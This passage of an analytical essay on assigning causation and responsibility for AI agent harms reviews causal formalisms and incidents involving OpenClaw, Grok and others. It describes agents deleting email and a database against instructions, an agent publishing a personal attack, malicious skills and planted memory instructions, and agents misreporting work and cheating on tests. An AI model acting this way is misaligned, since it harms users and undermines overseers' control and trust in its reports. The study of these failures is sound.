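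When two factors are each sufficient to cause a harm, κ can be 0 for both. Suppose an agent has two skills from different authors, and each sends a file containing a secret password to an outside server. The leak is certain with both skills and remains certain if either one is removed, so each skill's κ is 1 − 1 = 0, even though both leaked the password. The Shapley calculation gives a more sensible answer. Whichever skill is added first raises the probability of a leak from 0 to 1, and each skill is first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5.

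In the first example, we could replace the model with one that makes the same mistake in 8% of runs, instead of removing its bad decision. The original model's κ would then be 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02. If the replacement made the mistake in 15% of runs, κ would be −0.05, and the original model would look like a safety measure.

The definition allows for removing *or* neutralising a party's decisions while preserving its role, so it could support 0.1 or 0.02. The first number concerns this mistake, and the second concerns the choice of this model over another. The difference matters for PocketOS because Crane expected to be told to use a better model and replied that he was already running the best one on sale. If every available model would have made the same mistake about equally often, choosing Claude contributed almost nothing, although the mistake was still necessary for the deletion. Nobody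 has published those rates, and measuring them would be expensive. To tell an error rate of 10% from one of 8% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), an investigator would need about 3,200 runs of each model.

Shapley values also have problems. They require the probability of harm for every combination of factors, which means 8 combinations for three factors and more than a million for twenty. Some combinations make little sense, such as a deletion token with no agent to use it. The values also depend on how someone divides up the system. Suppose that in the first example the token and the missing confirmation were both Railway's, and the model was Anthropic's. If we count three factors, Railway's two total 0.067 and Anthropic's one gets 0.033. If we count two parties, each gets 0.05, even though the deletion is the same.

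### From contribution to responsibility

Hu and colleagues want κ in order to assign responsibility, a further step from finding causes. Their rule is that a party's responsibility ρ (rho) is proportional to its causal contribution, provided that it could have foreseen the harm:

ρ(*p*, ω) ∝ κ(*p*, ω, τ) × 1[ω ∈ *C*ₚ]

*C*ₚ is the set of harms that *p* could reasonably have foreseen, and the last term is 1 if the harm is in that set and 0 if it isn't. The standard is what a reasonably informed actor in that role should have anticipated, so that nobody benefits from deliberate ignorance. Crane did not know that wiping a volume would wipe its backups, but he later found the warning in Railway's documentation. The harm counts as foreseeable for him if someone running a production database should have read that warning beforehand.

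Any responsibility that the individual parties do not bear goes to an institutional layer, meaning the bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring, incident response or compensation. All the shares, including the institutional one, must add up to 1.

The three examples show where the rule works and where it breaks down.

With three necessary factors and three parties who could all foresee the harm, the parties' shares are equal, which seems reasonable, but their size depends on the constant of proportionality. The rule could give each party a third and institutions nothing, or each party a tenth and institutions seven tenths. Hu and colleagues say that requiring the shares to add up to 1 makes the proportions precise, but any such division meets that requirement, because the institutional share is defined as whatever is left over.

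With the two leaking skills, κ is 0 for both authors, so each has a responsibility of 0 and the whole burden falls on institutions, even if both authors wrote their leaks on purpose. Hu and colleagues include a clause against evasion, which prevents complexity from reducing a foreseeable contribution to nothing, but it applies only if κ is greater than 0. If a single author had published both skills, removing that author would remove both leaks, so κ would be 1, even though the harm would be the same.

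The institutions might not be responsible either. By the paper's definition, they bear the remainder when they had the authority and capacity to close the gap but failed to close it. If no institution meets that condition, nobody bears the responsibility of 1.

In the third example, the model maker's share depends heavily on the choice of comparison, assuming the parties' shares add up to the whole. The maker bears one third if the alternative is no mistake, but only one eleventh if the alternative is the slightly better model, because the three contributions are then 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1.

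Replacing κ with Shapley values would fix the second example, since each author would then bear half. It would not determine which comparison to use in the third. Foreseeability would also still be simplified to either 0 or 1, so a skill author who leaked the password deliberately would be treated the same as one who should have noticed the leak in testing.

Hu and colleagues do not expect the calculation to replace judgment. They split responsibility further into dimensions such as law, standards and professional duty. People have to choose the weights for these dimensions in each setting, and the paper expects them to disagree. It argues that an explicit weight gives people something to contest, which an unexplained verdict does not. That is a fair defence of writing the judgments down, but the result can look more exact than it is, because a share of 0.33 may rest on an estimated probability,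 an imagined replacement and a negotiated weight.

### Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causation

Philosophers and computer scientists knew about the two-skills problem long before there were AI agents. The standard answer comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published their best-known definition of *actual* causation in 2005. Halpern revised it in 2015. Actual causation concerns what caused a particular event, rather than what tends to cause events of that kind.

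The first step is to describe the situation with variables and equations for how each one depends on the others. The second is to apply a modified but-for test, in which a factor is a cause of a harm if both occurred and changing the factor would have prevented the harm while some chosen set of other variables kept their actual values. A cause must also be minimal, meaning that no part of it can be removed without failing the test. If the chosen set is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test.

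The extra clause matters most when there is a backup cause. Suppose the PocketOS agent had been near two files, each containing a token that could delete the database, and had used the first one it found. Without that token it would have used the second, so the first token fails the ordinary but-for test even though the agent used it to delete the database. Halpern and Pearl's account holds fixed the fact that the agent never used the second token. Under that condition, removing the first token prevents the deletion, so the first token counts as a cause and the second does not.

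Shapley values can't make this distinction. Either token alone would have been enough to cause the harm, so each gets 0.5, including the one that stayed in its file. Shapley values are calculated only from the probabilities of harm for different combinations, whereas Halpern and Pearl's account also uses what actually happened, which a trace records.

The two leaking skills are different because both leaked the secret. The 2005 definition counts each skill as a cause, because it allows us, with some restrictions, to imagine the other skill switched off and check whether the first then makes a difference. Under the 2015 version, the pair is the cause and each skill is only part of it. Hana Chockler and Halpern also proposed a degree of responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. Each skill becomes decisive once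 the other is switched off, so *k* is 1 and its degree of responsibility is 1/2.

| Case | κ | Shapley value | Halpern and Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three necessary factors, harm probability 0.1 | 0.1 each | 0.033 each | If the harm occurs, each is a cause |
| Two skills that both leak the secret | 0 each | 0.5 each | Each is a cause (2005), or part of a joint cause (2015) |
| One token used, one spare token unused | 0 each | 0.5 each | Only the used token is a cause |

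The account is limited in a way that matters for agents, because its answers depend on the variables someone chooses. If the description of the two tokens includes only whether each token was present, not which one the agent used, its equations are the same as those for the two skills, and the account can't distinguish the two cases. A party to a dispute could choose variables that favor its side.

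The equations are also hard to write, because they must specify what would have happened if something had been different, and a trace contains only what did happen. For ordinary software, an engineer can often work this out from the code. For the model, somebody would have to guess or run it again, and since its output is partly random, the result is a probability. Halpern and Pearl's basic definition assumes that the equations determine the outcome once the background conditions are fixed. One can treat the random draw as a background condition, but nobody knows what the same draw would have produced in a different model.

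The account also doesn't shorten the list of causes in the PocketOS case, because several factors were necessary. The model's decision, the broad token and the missing confirmation all remain causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later added a ranking that gives priority to causes that depart from what is normal. This is closer to how people talk, since nobody blames a fire on oxygen. But someone then has to decide what was normal, and Boran and Crane disagree about that. Boran complains that no careful founder leaves such a token lying around, while Crane complains that no careful hosting company issues one.

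### Whom people pick as the cause

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies of how people choose among several causes. Participants from the UK and the US read versions of the same story, in which an AI system and a man called Henry Brown are both involved in the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much each had caused the outcome, how much blame each deserved, how well each could have foreseen it, and how likely the outcome would have been without each one.

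In the first study's story, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI chooses to do so by hacking. The 50 participants rated the AI 80.4 for causality and Brown 42.2, with similar ratings for blame (78.4 and 45). They rated the AI higher even though Brown's request triggered the hack, so he would pass a but-for test too. Of the participants' explanations for their ratings, 26% referred to intention or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy and 18% to the breaking of a norm.

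The later studies changed who decided what, and who else was involved. These are the average ratings for causality:

| Study | Version of the story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Brown orders the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| 2 | Brown asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| 2 | AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | – |
| 3 | AI orders the hack, Brown carries it out | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
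| 3 | AI tells Brown to make money, Brown chooses hacking | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
| 4 | Brown orders the hack, developer had ignored a warning from its tests | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| 4 | Brown asks for money, AI chooses hacking, developer had not tested enough | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | Brown orders the hack, AI described as two parts | 88.7 | 51.8 (language model), 56.7 (tool) | – |
| 5 | Brown asks for money, AI described as two parts | 25.0 | 68.7 (language model), 78.4 (tool) | – |

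The second study shows most clearly that people judge causes by more than the but-for test. When Brown ordered the hack, participants thought the hack was about equally unlikely without him (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22), but they rated him 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as having little autonomy, and so treat whoever gave the order as the cause. When the AI chose the method, participants rated it as the main cause. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

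In the third study, Brown and the AI swapped roles, and people rated the human as more of a cause than an AI in the same role. An AI that gave a vague instruction to make money scored 27.4 for causality, whereas Brown had scored 50.9 for giving the same instruction. Brown scored 92.7 when he chose and carried out the hack, compared with 79.5 for an AI that did so.

The fourth study added the developer, a company far removed from the hack. Participants rated it close to Brown when he ordered the hack, and slightly above the AI when the AI chose it, though neither difference was statistically significant. Adding the developer lowered Brown's causality rating from 50.9 to 38.1 in the version where he only asked for money, even though he also left the AI unsupervised in that version while he went shopping. It did not significantly change the AI's rating. Carro and Lagnado see this as evidence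 against a "responsibility gap", the idea that nobody can be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous AI does. The study shows that people are willing to hold developers responsible, but philosophers who worry about the gap are mostly asking whether people are right to do so.

These results come from one story, which told participants as fact that the AI "decided, autonomously" to hack the bank. Such a claim is hard to verify about a real agent. Participants also disagreed widely. In the first study, ratings of Brown as a cause had a standard deviation of 33 points, so many people thought he was a major cause and many others thought he was hardly one at all.

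PocketOS resembles the versions in which the user makes a harmless request, the AI chooses a destructive method, and a company has left out a safeguard. The fourth study suggests that people would blame the AI and the vendors and be lenient towards Crane. Many of his critics did the opposite, likely because Brown was an ordinary user, while Crane ran the company, set up the agent and had left a powerful token in a file. Carro and Lagnado did not test such an operator, and operators are involved in most of the harms that agents cause at work.

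The fifth study is the most relevant to agents, because it divides the AI into a language model that interprets the request and plans the steps, and a tool that carries them out. When the AI chose the hacking, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the language model (78.4 versus 68.7). An engineer would probably say the reverse about a typical agent, where the framework executes the calls the model proposes. But in the story, the tool "autonomously" retrieved people's login details, so participants had some reason to think it made decisions too.

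Carro and Lagnado also report that dividing the AI into parts lowered its causality rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but the second figure is for the language model alone. The tool scored almost the same as the undivided AI, and the two parts averaged about 73.5. Brown's rating fell much more, from 50.9 to 25.0, although his request was the same and the only new information was about how AI agents are built. Different people rated the two versions, so chance may explain some of his drop, but the drop is too large for chance to explain all of it. If readers of real incident reports react the same way, listing the model, the framework and the token separately could make the operator look less responsible than writing only "the AI agent", even though the facts are the same.

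## How can a framework, a skill or a stored file cause harm without showing it?

A model acts on its context, and users see little of it. In OpenClaw, the context includes tool descriptions and workspace files as well as the conversation, according to *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026). If any of this text is missing, out of date or false, the model can respond sensibly to what it reads and still do something harmful, and to the user it looks as if the model has misbehaved.

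Let *u* be the user's request, *s* the stored material (files, skills, earlier messages), and *B* the software that builds the context *c*. Then

*c* = *B*(*u*, *s*) and *y* ~ *p*(*y* | *c*, *w*)

The second expression means that a model with weights *w* draws its output *y* at random, with probabilities that depend on the context *c*. The user knows *u* and sees *y*. A fault in *B* or *s* changes *c*, and therefore *y*, while *w* stays the same. The user can't easily distinguish such a fault from a worse model or an unlucky draw.

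One way to tell whether the model or its context caused a harm is to give the same model a correct context and see whether the harm goes away. But someone first has to notice what was wrong with the context, and a missing sentence is easy to overlook.

### An agent that deleted its user's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes the screenshots, in which she tells the agent three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. to stop. It kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

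Yue attributed the deletions to compaction, the step in which a framework replaces a long context with a summary. Her instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the summary had lost the instruction. On this account, the agent didn't defy the instruction, because by then its context no longer contained it. Many people had first assumed that the agent was disobedient, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text, says that it ignored her commands.

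It matters where the instruction was stored. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass* lists four layers of memory in OpenClaw: the files that load at startup, the session transcript, the model's context window, and a search index of stored material. Yue gave her instruction in the chat and did not save it to a file. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, text in the agent's MEMORY.md file would in effect have survived compaction.

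Later accounts of the incident differ on the details. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the instruction as "Do not delete any emails" and says the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas the OECD entry says it deleted hundreds of emails. Jin and colleagues write that compression pushed safety constraints out of the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a framework puts before the conversation. They credit the story to *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which discusses loss through compression only in general terms. An engineer who relied on Jin and colleagues' version might spend a long time checking the system prompt, when the lost sentence was in the chat.

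Another survey, *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), correctly identifies compression as a cause of this kind of failure, but classifies the failure under rogue agents and calls it "internal alignment failure". That label points to the model's goals. If Yue is right, a developer could have prevented the deletion by changing how the framework writes summaries.

### Does losing the instruction explain the deletions?

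Yue published screenshots but not the summary that her agent read. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested her explanation by reconstructing the incident. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions without acting on them. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using a summarising prompt chosen to match the incident. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

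The experiment covered 100 sessions, with 20 random seeds for each of five versions of the message. The agent deleted no email before compaction. After compaction, it deleted email in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the user's condition.

This before-and-after comparison has a weakness, because the agent was told to continue only after compaction and might take "continue" as approval. It is better to compare the sessions that lost the condition with those that kept it, since all of them received such a message. The agent deleted email in 37% of the sessions where the summary lost the condition (28 of 75) and 8% of those where the summary kept it (2 of 25). The 100 sessions came from only 20 seeds, so they are not independent trials, but the gap is large.

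The missing sentence doesn't fully explain the deletions. In 47 sessions the agent had lost the condition but deleted nothing. When Wang and colleagues repeated the condition in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. The summary may be part of the reason. In one session they describe, it had changed a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent reading both that summary and the restated condition would have conflicting instructions, and which one it followed would depend partly on the model.

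The problem also occurs outside email. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 kinds of conditions into long conversations and found that the compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of them on average. On one set of tool-using conversations, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the context grew. Of the 126 conditions that people had written in real software bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6%.

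The remedy leaves the model and the summarising software unchanged. A small language model reads the user's messages and copies any standing conditions to a separate list, which the framework attaches to the summary. Over 90% of the conditions then survived. In test questions with one compliant and one non-compliant answer, the share of compliant answers rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. This is strong evidence that the framework can determine whether a model follows the user's conditions, although answering a question correctly is easier than behaving well through a long task.

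Compaction also can't explain why Yue's later messages had no effect, since she sent them during the deletions. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", as readers pointed out to her. All three of her messages contained other words, so the framework may have treated them as ordinary conversation. The screenshots don't show whether the messages reached the model before it issued its next commands. Its failure to stop looks much worse if they did.

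Public reaction concentrated on people other than whoever wrote the software that shortened the conversation. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to move from the test inbox to the real one. The researcher Kate Crawford used the case to ask how companies could be prevented from saying that "the algorithm did it".

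A test in *Taming OpenClaw* produced a similar-looking failure with no sign of a lost instruction. A user reported a suspicious crawler and told the agent to eliminate the risk completely, with "no need for confirmation". The agent tried to block the addresses it had found and to change the settings of its own gateway, the program that connects it to its users. When both attempts failed, it shut the gateway down and could not restart it. Deng and colleagues call this intent drift, because a sequence of individually reasonable steps went beyond what the user had authorised. That seems too generous to the request, which had asked for complete elimination without confirmation. Without the session log, the researchers could not have told from the dead gateway whether an instruction had gone missing or had been too broad.

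### Grok's outdated instructions

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". On 9 July xAI's founder, Elon Musk, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and therefore open to manipulation. His explanation suggested that users had provoked the posts and that the model had followed their prompts too readily.

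Three days later the company gave a more specific explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had accidentally brought back old instructions. They were live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of them, including a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.

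This is a plausible mechanism. If the post in the context is extremist and the instructions call for a reply in the same tone, an extremist reply follows them quite closely. The mechanism also fits Musk's remark, since the instructions required much of the compliance he complained about. The timing fits too. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific is 3 p.m., or 6 p.m. on the US East Coast, and Storyboard18 reports that Grok's account was frozen that Tuesday evening.

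xAI said that it had identified the harmful lines by experimenting with changes to the instructions. That is the right kind of test, but outsiders have only the company's summary of it. xAI also published Grok's new system prompt, so anyone can read the replacement. Doing so does not establish what the model was reading on 7 July.

The weakest part of the statement is the claim, reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, that the fault lay in the prompt rather than the underlying language model. The change may well have been outside the model, but such a change can be necessary for a harm without being sufficient. Another model with the same instructions might have been rude about political correctness and still refused to praise Hitler. Testing this would require giving several models the same instructions and posts and comparing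 their replies. Without that comparison, xAI's account explains why the behavior started that night but doesn't rule out the model as a contributing cause.

A related fault appeared within days in the newer model Grok 4. According to xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), users asked the model for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme from the earlier incident, which then became part of its context. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI again adjusted the prompts, but this time it blamed search results rather than old instructions.

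The symptoms of Grok's two faults looked alike but their causes differed, as with the two declines in Claude's quality. Both faults reached the model as text.

### Skills that do their job and something else

An OpenClaw skill usually includes a SKILL.md file that defines the skill's purpose, when to use it and what it can do. Jin and colleagues explain that when a skill loads, this text enters the context and influences the model's reasoning. A skill can therefore affect a decision even if none of its code runs. The text might include instructions about which tool to prefer, which question not to ask, or which result to trust.

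Deng and colleagues demonstrated this with a false weather skill. They made its description more likely to attract weather requests than the legitimate skill's. An ordinary weather question then went to the false skill, which returned an answer the attacker had chosen. Someone who received that answer would probably think the model had made it up.

An agent can cause harm while its output looks normal. In one test from *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026), a user asked the agent to check the style of a blog post. The style-checking skill produced a plausible summary of the post's readability, but its code also wrote an unsafe file. In another test, the user asked for a health check on a web server. Altered instructions and a matching skill added a step that looked like routine validation, and the agent created a file in the folder for scheduled jobs while giving the user a normal-looking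 report.

The researchers found the extra file by comparing the run with one in a clean workspace, where the agent only performed the check. An ordinary user has no clean run to compare, so if the scheduled job caused damage a month later, they would be unlikely to suspect the health check.

Skills can also cause trouble without malice. Jin and colleagues observed that a large rewrite of OpenClaw broke many existing skills at once, because the platform had not guaranteed that the interfaces would stay the same. They warn that a partly broken skill may return incomplete results without an error message, and the agent may then base later decisions on them. If a contacts skill failed in this way, the agent might get half a mailing list and treat it as complete. To the user, the agent would seem to have forgotten to invite half the department, even though the model had used the list correctly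 and the skill's author had changed nothing.

#### How many skills are unsafe?

Jin and colleagues report that 335 malicious skills have appeared on ClawHub, out of a total of more than 5,700. That would be about 6%, but the 335 may include skills that ClawHub has since removed. Both numbers date from spring 2026, and such a young catalogue may have changed a great deal by December.

Jin and colleagues also state that about 26% of the tools contributed by the OpenClaw community had security vulnerabilities, citing Deng and colleagues. But Deng and colleagues took the figure from an audit by Liu and colleagues, *Agent Skills in the Wild*, and describe it as covering community-contributed agent tools, without limiting it to ClawHub. And a vulnerability is only a weakness that someone could exploit. The 26% and the 6% therefore measure different things, and neither is the chance that a particular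 skill will cause harm.

#### Skills that are harmless separately

Reviewing skills one at a time can miss problems that arise only in combination. Suppose the firm with the salary budget installs a contacts skill and a mail skill from different authors. The contacts skill instructs the agent to use the most recently used list when a group's name is ambiguous, and its author assumes that someone will check the recipients before anything is sent. The mail skill instructs the agent not to ask the user about recipients that came from a contacts lookup, and its author assumes that a lookup returns the right people.

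Either instruction would be reasonable if the other were more cautious. Together they lead the model to send the budget to the contractors without asking first. A reviewer reading one of the files would find nothing malicious, and the trace would show the model choosing the list and sending the email. Both skills are but-for causes of the harm, since a more cautious instruction in either one would have prevented it.

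The number of combinations makes this hard for a marketplace to check. A catalogue of 5,700 skills has about 16 million possible pairs and more than 30 billion possible groups of three. An operator with ten installed skills has only 45 pairs to check. Operators are therefore better placed than ClawHub to test combinations, although few are likely to have the time or expertise.

The evidence that combinations cause harm in practice is suggestive. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. They conclude that the problems tend to involve interactions among untrusted inputs, the model, tools, memory and settings, and are not isolated bugs. In an example based on one of the posts, a user asks the agent to debug a project. The agent sensibly opens the configuration files, and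 passwords from them end up in its answer, which can happen without any part breaking. But Akhond and colleagues treat the posts and issues as reports of concerns, not confirmed vulnerabilities, and their examples go far beyond skills. How often two approved skills cause harm together remains unclear.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. After a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the proposal, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) discusses the incident as part of a wider study of accountability. The agent had a blog and accounts on GitHub and X, all under an identity that could pass for human, and it described itself as "a scientific coding specialist". Its operator remained unidentified for more than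 a week.

That week, the agent was the only party anyone could see, so people argued about it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. These came mainly from discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the original proposal. Whom readers first suspected apparently depended on whose version they read first.

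At least four explanations are possible. The model might tend to retaliate after a rejection. OpenClaw's default persona template might encourage it, since it tells the agent "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". The operator might have added something provocative to SOUL.md, the file that holds an OpenClaw agent's persona. Or a person might simply have told the agent to write the post. Each would leave different evidence:

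| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Model | Agents running the same model sometimes publish attacks after a rejection, even with a neutral persona |
| Default template | Attacks occur with the unedited template and become rarer without its lines about identity |
| Operator's SOUL.md | Attacks are more common with the operator's version of the file than with the default |
| Direct instruction | The trace contains a message from the operator asking for such a post |

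The first three explanations can all be true at once. A model might be slightly inclined to argue, the template might give it an identity to defend, and the operator's file might contain an instruction not to back down.

The template can't be ruled out just because it comes with OpenClaw by default and most agents have not attacked anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the default setup leads to an attack after one rejection in 10,000. Among 10,000 rejections, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (0.9999)^10,000, or about 63%. With enough agents at work, one can attack even if its file contains nothing unusual. A single incident is therefore weak evidence of which text mattered.

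The speed of events is only weak evidence that the operator gave no direct instruction. Nguyen and colleagues write that the sequence, from proposal to published attack, was too fast for a human to intervene. This makes careful supervision unlikely, but the operator could have typed a one-sentence instruction in a few seconds or left a general one days earlier.

The operator later gave an anonymous account, which established that a person was running the agent and makes a direct order less likely. Nguyen and colleagues report that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack, and someone who had ordered it would presumably know. But this depends on the word of a person who had good reason to deny giving the order and, being anonymous, risked little by denying it.

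Even a genuine copy of the persona file, SOUL.md, would establish only what text was available to the model, not how much that text affected its behavior. OpenClaw agents can also edit files in their own workspace, as Yue's agent did when it added a rule to MEMORY.md, so a provocative line might come from the template, the operator or the agent itself. If the agent wrote the line in response to earlier arguments online, the model and its persona file are less clearly separate causes.

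Some combination of model and persona is the most plausible explanation on the available evidence. A direct order is less likely but can't be ruled out. Working out how much the model, the template and the operator's changes each contributed would require the exact model, the material the agent had read, and many runs with different versions of the file. Shambaugh and others were trying to trace the agent to its owner at the time, but finding the owner would not have been enough to determine the cause.

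### Harm that arrives long after its cause

Besides losing needed text through compaction, an agent can keep text in persistent memory that should have been deleted. OpenClaw stores its memory as ordinary text files, including daily notes and the long-term file MEMORY.md, and what it saves in one session can enter the context of another weeks later.

In a test by Deng and colleagues, planted instructions made an agent write to its memory that it should refuse any request containing the term "C++". In a later session, a user asked for a simple C++ program and the agent refused. The planted instructions were no longer in the conversation, so a user would see an unexplained refusal and might well blame the model's safety training. Deng and colleagues note that such attacks are "difficult to attribute once the initial injection disappears".

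Memory can also cause harm through notes that were true when the agent wrote them, and these are harder to notice than a false rule about C++. Suppose that in March the firm's agent records that "the project group" means the contractors' list, which is correct because contractors are doing all the work on the project that month. By June the firm has formed a project group of its own staff, and an employee asks the agent to send the salary budget to the project group. The agent finds the note and sends the file to forty contractors.

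An engineer who has only June's trace can see that the agent used the note, but not who wrote it or why. March's trace would show this, unless the firm deletes traces after 30 days. Even with both traces, it is hard to identify a faulty step. The agent was right to record the meaning in March, and in June it had no reason to think the meaning had changed. The fault is that nobody updated the note or gave it an expiry date, and this omission didn't happen at any particular moment between March and June.

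An agent's memory can carry information from one person to another, as well as from one date to another. Jin and colleagues imagine a lab whose members share one agent. One student tells it about a medical appointment on Friday afternoon. Later, another student asks who is free on Friday, and the first student's private information affects the answer. Jin and colleagues also cite a study by Gu and colleagues in which a single malicious image, placed in one agent's memory, eventually spread through a system of up to a million agents during their normal interactions. An agent near the end of such a chain could cause harm even if its operator never had contact with the original source.

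One defence is to store each memory with a record of where it came from. *ZoneClaw* (2026) separates remembered material into zones, so that a planted procedure stays apart from the information an agent uses to choose its actions. In one archived trial, the planted procedure would have sent a hidden copy of an email to an outsider. A new session included some of the harmless stored values in the email, as the user had asked, but took the recipient from a store the procedure had not reached, so the email went only to the right person. This was a single trial by the system's designers, so it shows how the defence can work but not how often it does. Recording sources would also help an investigator trace a suspicious line back to the session or document it came from.

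Jin and colleagues suggest marking new memories, quarantining them or letting them expire. An expiry date would have helped the firm in June, but a source label alone would not have, because the note came from a legitimate session. Deng and colleagues propose saving regular snapshots of memory so that an operator can restore a version known to be good. Comparing snapshots could also narrow down when a bad rule first appeared, provided the operator keeps a copy of the corrupted version before restoring the old one.

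Ordinary repairs can destroy the same evidence. After deleting Yue's email, her agent apologised and said it would add her request as a permanent rule. This was a sensible precaution, but it changed the context the agent would read from then on. Anyone who reran the agent the next day to find out why it had ignored her would have been testing a different setup from the one that deleted the email.

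## Can the model say why it acted, or can we look inside it?

The easiest way to find out why an agent did something is to ask it. Yue's agent apologised for deleting her email, and the PocketOS agent wrote what Crane called a confession. But a model may have no way to observe the calculation that produced its earlier command, even though people tend to read its answers as testimony. The reasoning that many models write before acting is better evidence. Researchers can also measure the network directly, which is called interpretability. Each method can establish something about why the agent acted, but none covers the whole agent.

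### Asking the agent afterwards

When a user asks an agent why it ran a command, the model writes an answer from its context, just as it wrote the command. It can read the trace of the session, so it can often describe its actions correctly. Explaining its reasons is harder, because the trace contains the earlier text and the command, but not the billions of multiplications that led from the text to the command. Servers often keep some internal values from earlier in a session, so a model might have a little access to its past computation. But ordinary training doesn't check answers about reasons against those values.

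An investigator can test how much an agent's explanation of its own action adds by giving the same trace to a different model and asking why the agent acted as it did. If the second model gives much the same explanation, the agent's version contains nothing that couldn't have been worked out from the trace. It might still be correct, but the fact that the agent wrote it is no reason to believe it.

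Something close to this test happened by accident in February 2026. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, chat access and a command line. In one trial, two agents, Ash and Flux, were talking on Discord. Flux received its own messages back, tagged with its user ID, and took them for someone else's. It concluded that it was "the same agent in two session contexts" or a copy, and began posting its source code to compare with its supposed twin's. Flux's explanation of its own behaviour was wrong, but Ash, which was watching and ran the same model, Kimi K2.5, correctly wrote that Flux was reading its own messages and taking them for another Flux's.

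Agents can also be wrong about what they did, which is easier to check than why they did it. A researcher, Natalie, gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it offered to reset its whole email setup and did so after she had approved this twice. It then claimed that the secret was gone, but it had deleted only the setup on its own machine. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

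The false account then spread. When asked the next day to summarise its work, Ash posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that "Nuclear options work". Another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting the password without authorisation, although Natalie had supplied the password herself. Anyone collecting statements from the agents would have found that Ash's report, Ash's post and the other agent's accusation all agreed on a deletion that never happened, because the post and the accusation were both based on Ash's mistaken report.

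Ash's post also presented the episode as proof that it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures", but the state of its tools explains the reset better. The researchers had not finished setting up the email tools, so Ash couldn't delete an individual message, and they had given it unrestricted use of the command line, so it could remove the whole program. If Ash could have deleted the message, it probably wouldn't have reset the program.

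Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often agents misreport. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting strangers talk to an agent. In a more systematic test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did, and that most would not admit it when asked.

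Self-explanations are still worth collecting because they can help an investigator decide where to look. If the office agent answers that it took the contractors' list from a note it saved in March, an engineer can open the note and use it as evidence instead of the agent's answer.

### Reasoning written before the act

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they reply or call a tool. This has two advantages over an explanation given after a complaint. The complaint can't have influenced the reasoning, because the model wrote it beforehand. The reasoning can also be a cause of the action, because it is part of the context the model uses to choose what to do, though it may leave out the factor that mattered most.

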